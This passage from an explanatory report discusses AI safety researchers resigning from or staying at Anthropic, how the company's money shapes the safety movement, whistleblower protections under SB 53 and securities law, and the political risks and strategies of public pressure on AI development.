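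Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. In his reply, which Axios quotes, he wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". His estimate of the risk is not unusual in the field. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from losing control of AI at 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who stayed, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

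Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they would keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which an employee can do without resigning. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, where he can still work on frontier models but no longer answers to a company that builds them.

### Influence or cover

People who stay at the companies can see things that outsiders can't, and executives have to take some notice of them because skilled researchers are hard to replace. Brockman's withdrawn donation is a clear example of this influence. Hubinger's reply to Coxon shows another kind, since a serving head of alignment is harder to dismiss than a former employee. If everyone who feared extinction resigned, the people least worried about it would still be building the models.

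*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, calls helping frontier research one of the gravest mistakes a person can make, because it brings superhuman machines closer while nobody is on track to align them. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* extends the objection to safety staff at AI companies. It argues that their presence helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. It adds that managers can reassign them, and that long hours among well-paid colleagues may weaken their judgement.

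Sharma's resignation letter offers some support for the last point. He was proud of his work on safeguards at Anthropic but wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Gizmodo.

The strength of these arguments depends on the employee's job. Coxon spent most of his career making models more capable, so his departure slightly reduced the work he thought dangerous. A company can probably replace one such researcher, and the publicity had a far greater effect than the lost labour. If Hubinger left, Anthropic could keep training models with less alignment work. His resignation would be justified only if the company's reputation for safety did more harm than his research does good. Nobody has measured either effect, and the employees who must judge them have salaries and shares at stake.

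### Dependence on one company

Lawrence Chan's worry that safety researchers are concentrated at Anthropic also applies to money. Public First Action, part of the Public First network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News examined its records for *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Transformer reported in March that Anthropic's employees planned to give away billions, much of which could reach non-profits linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded AI safety.

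If Anthropic changed its position or its share price collapsed, campaigners and researchers could lose much of their funding at once. Groups that depend on donations from the company's staff may hesitate to criticise it, even if nobody asks them to be quiet. The money also makes the charge of regulatory capture easier to believe. Some supporters of regulation accept it reluctantly. In The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action said he would prefer that none of these committees existed, but while they do, he wants some of the money on the side of regulation.

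The concentration of people can affect what insiders say. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he explained his views in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He spoke only for himself, but he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. This is ordinary courtesy and does not mean anyone changed the text, but the public would learn more about a company from people who do not need to consider its reaction.

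### What protects a whistleblower

Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss in private. The distinction matters legally because whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a violation or a specific danger, and racing towards superintelligence is not illegal.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher might not qualify, so Coxon may not have had this protection until his last week at Anthropic.

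US securities law offers another route at Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the regulator can pay them if their information leads to large penalties. A researcher who knew that Anthropic had hidden a serious risk from investors could use this law, but it would not help one who thought the company had disclosed the risk honestly and was wrong to take it.

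Money can also discourage people from speaking. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. It abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it. Ordinary vesting rules still make it expensive to leave early, as Coxon did, and no whistleblower law compensates people for that loss.

### Where public pressure could go wrong

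Opposition to AI could become one party's cause. McHugh and colleagues describe the midterm backlash against technology companies as Democratic, although many Republican voters share it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. If Republican politicians come to see AI safety as a Democratic demand, it will be harder to find 60 votes for it in the Senate. The election could instead make the issue less partisan. Before losing his seat, Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had courted data centres, promised to stop issuing permits for them.

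Voters may also get a law that does little about the danger safety researchers fear. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new data centres until Congress made AI safe, shared its gains and stopped it from raising utility prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* objects that the bill never defines "safe" and does not discuss how to reach an international treaty. It calls safety advocates "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, since environmental and labour groups have more members and larger lobbies. A ban would slow the growth of American compute, which could delay the next models. But a company short of chips could keep training by serving fewer customers, or build data centres in another country.

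People who share this worry disagree about which allies to seek. A reader of *Have we already lost?* thinks that vague hostility to AI could make good safety laws harder to pass, and prefers a deal in which safety advocates accept some federal preemption in return for useful rules. A reader of Transformer's article wants safety advocates to earn the populist left's trust by supporting it on energy bills and jobs. That reader thinks Anthropic's political money has already damaged the relationship by helping to defeat the progressive Nida Allam in a North Carolina primary. Transformer doubts that the coalition will last but sees few alternatives, since strong expert proposals have little chance in the current political climate.

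Violence is a further danger. The reader of *Have we already lost?* mentions a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman, and fears that such incidents could turn the public against AI safety even when the attackers have little or no connection to it. They would also give companies a legitimate reason to be more secretive about their staff and sites, although most safety proposals depend on giving outsiders access.

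### Preparing without waiting for voters

Some people prefer to work on things that do not need majority public support. Technical researchers among them try to improve alignment, monitoring and testing, either inside an AI company or at an organisation such as METR. Others want to help society withstand more capable AI, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers find them or by screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. In spring 2026, OpenAI's Boaz Barak, quoted in Transformer, saw some good news in alignment but thought society was not ready for AI and showed no signs of getting ready.

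LawAI describes a related strategy for governments, which it calls "radical optionality". Governments would avoid overregulating in the short term while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. Politicians who disagree about the risk of extinction could still agree to hire experts and collect incident reports. But a government would still have to decide when to use its new powers, and the companies and voters who oppose a slowdown now would probably oppose it then. More secure software and better-prepared hospitals would limit the damage from many attacks, but would offer little protection against a superintelligence that could get around them.
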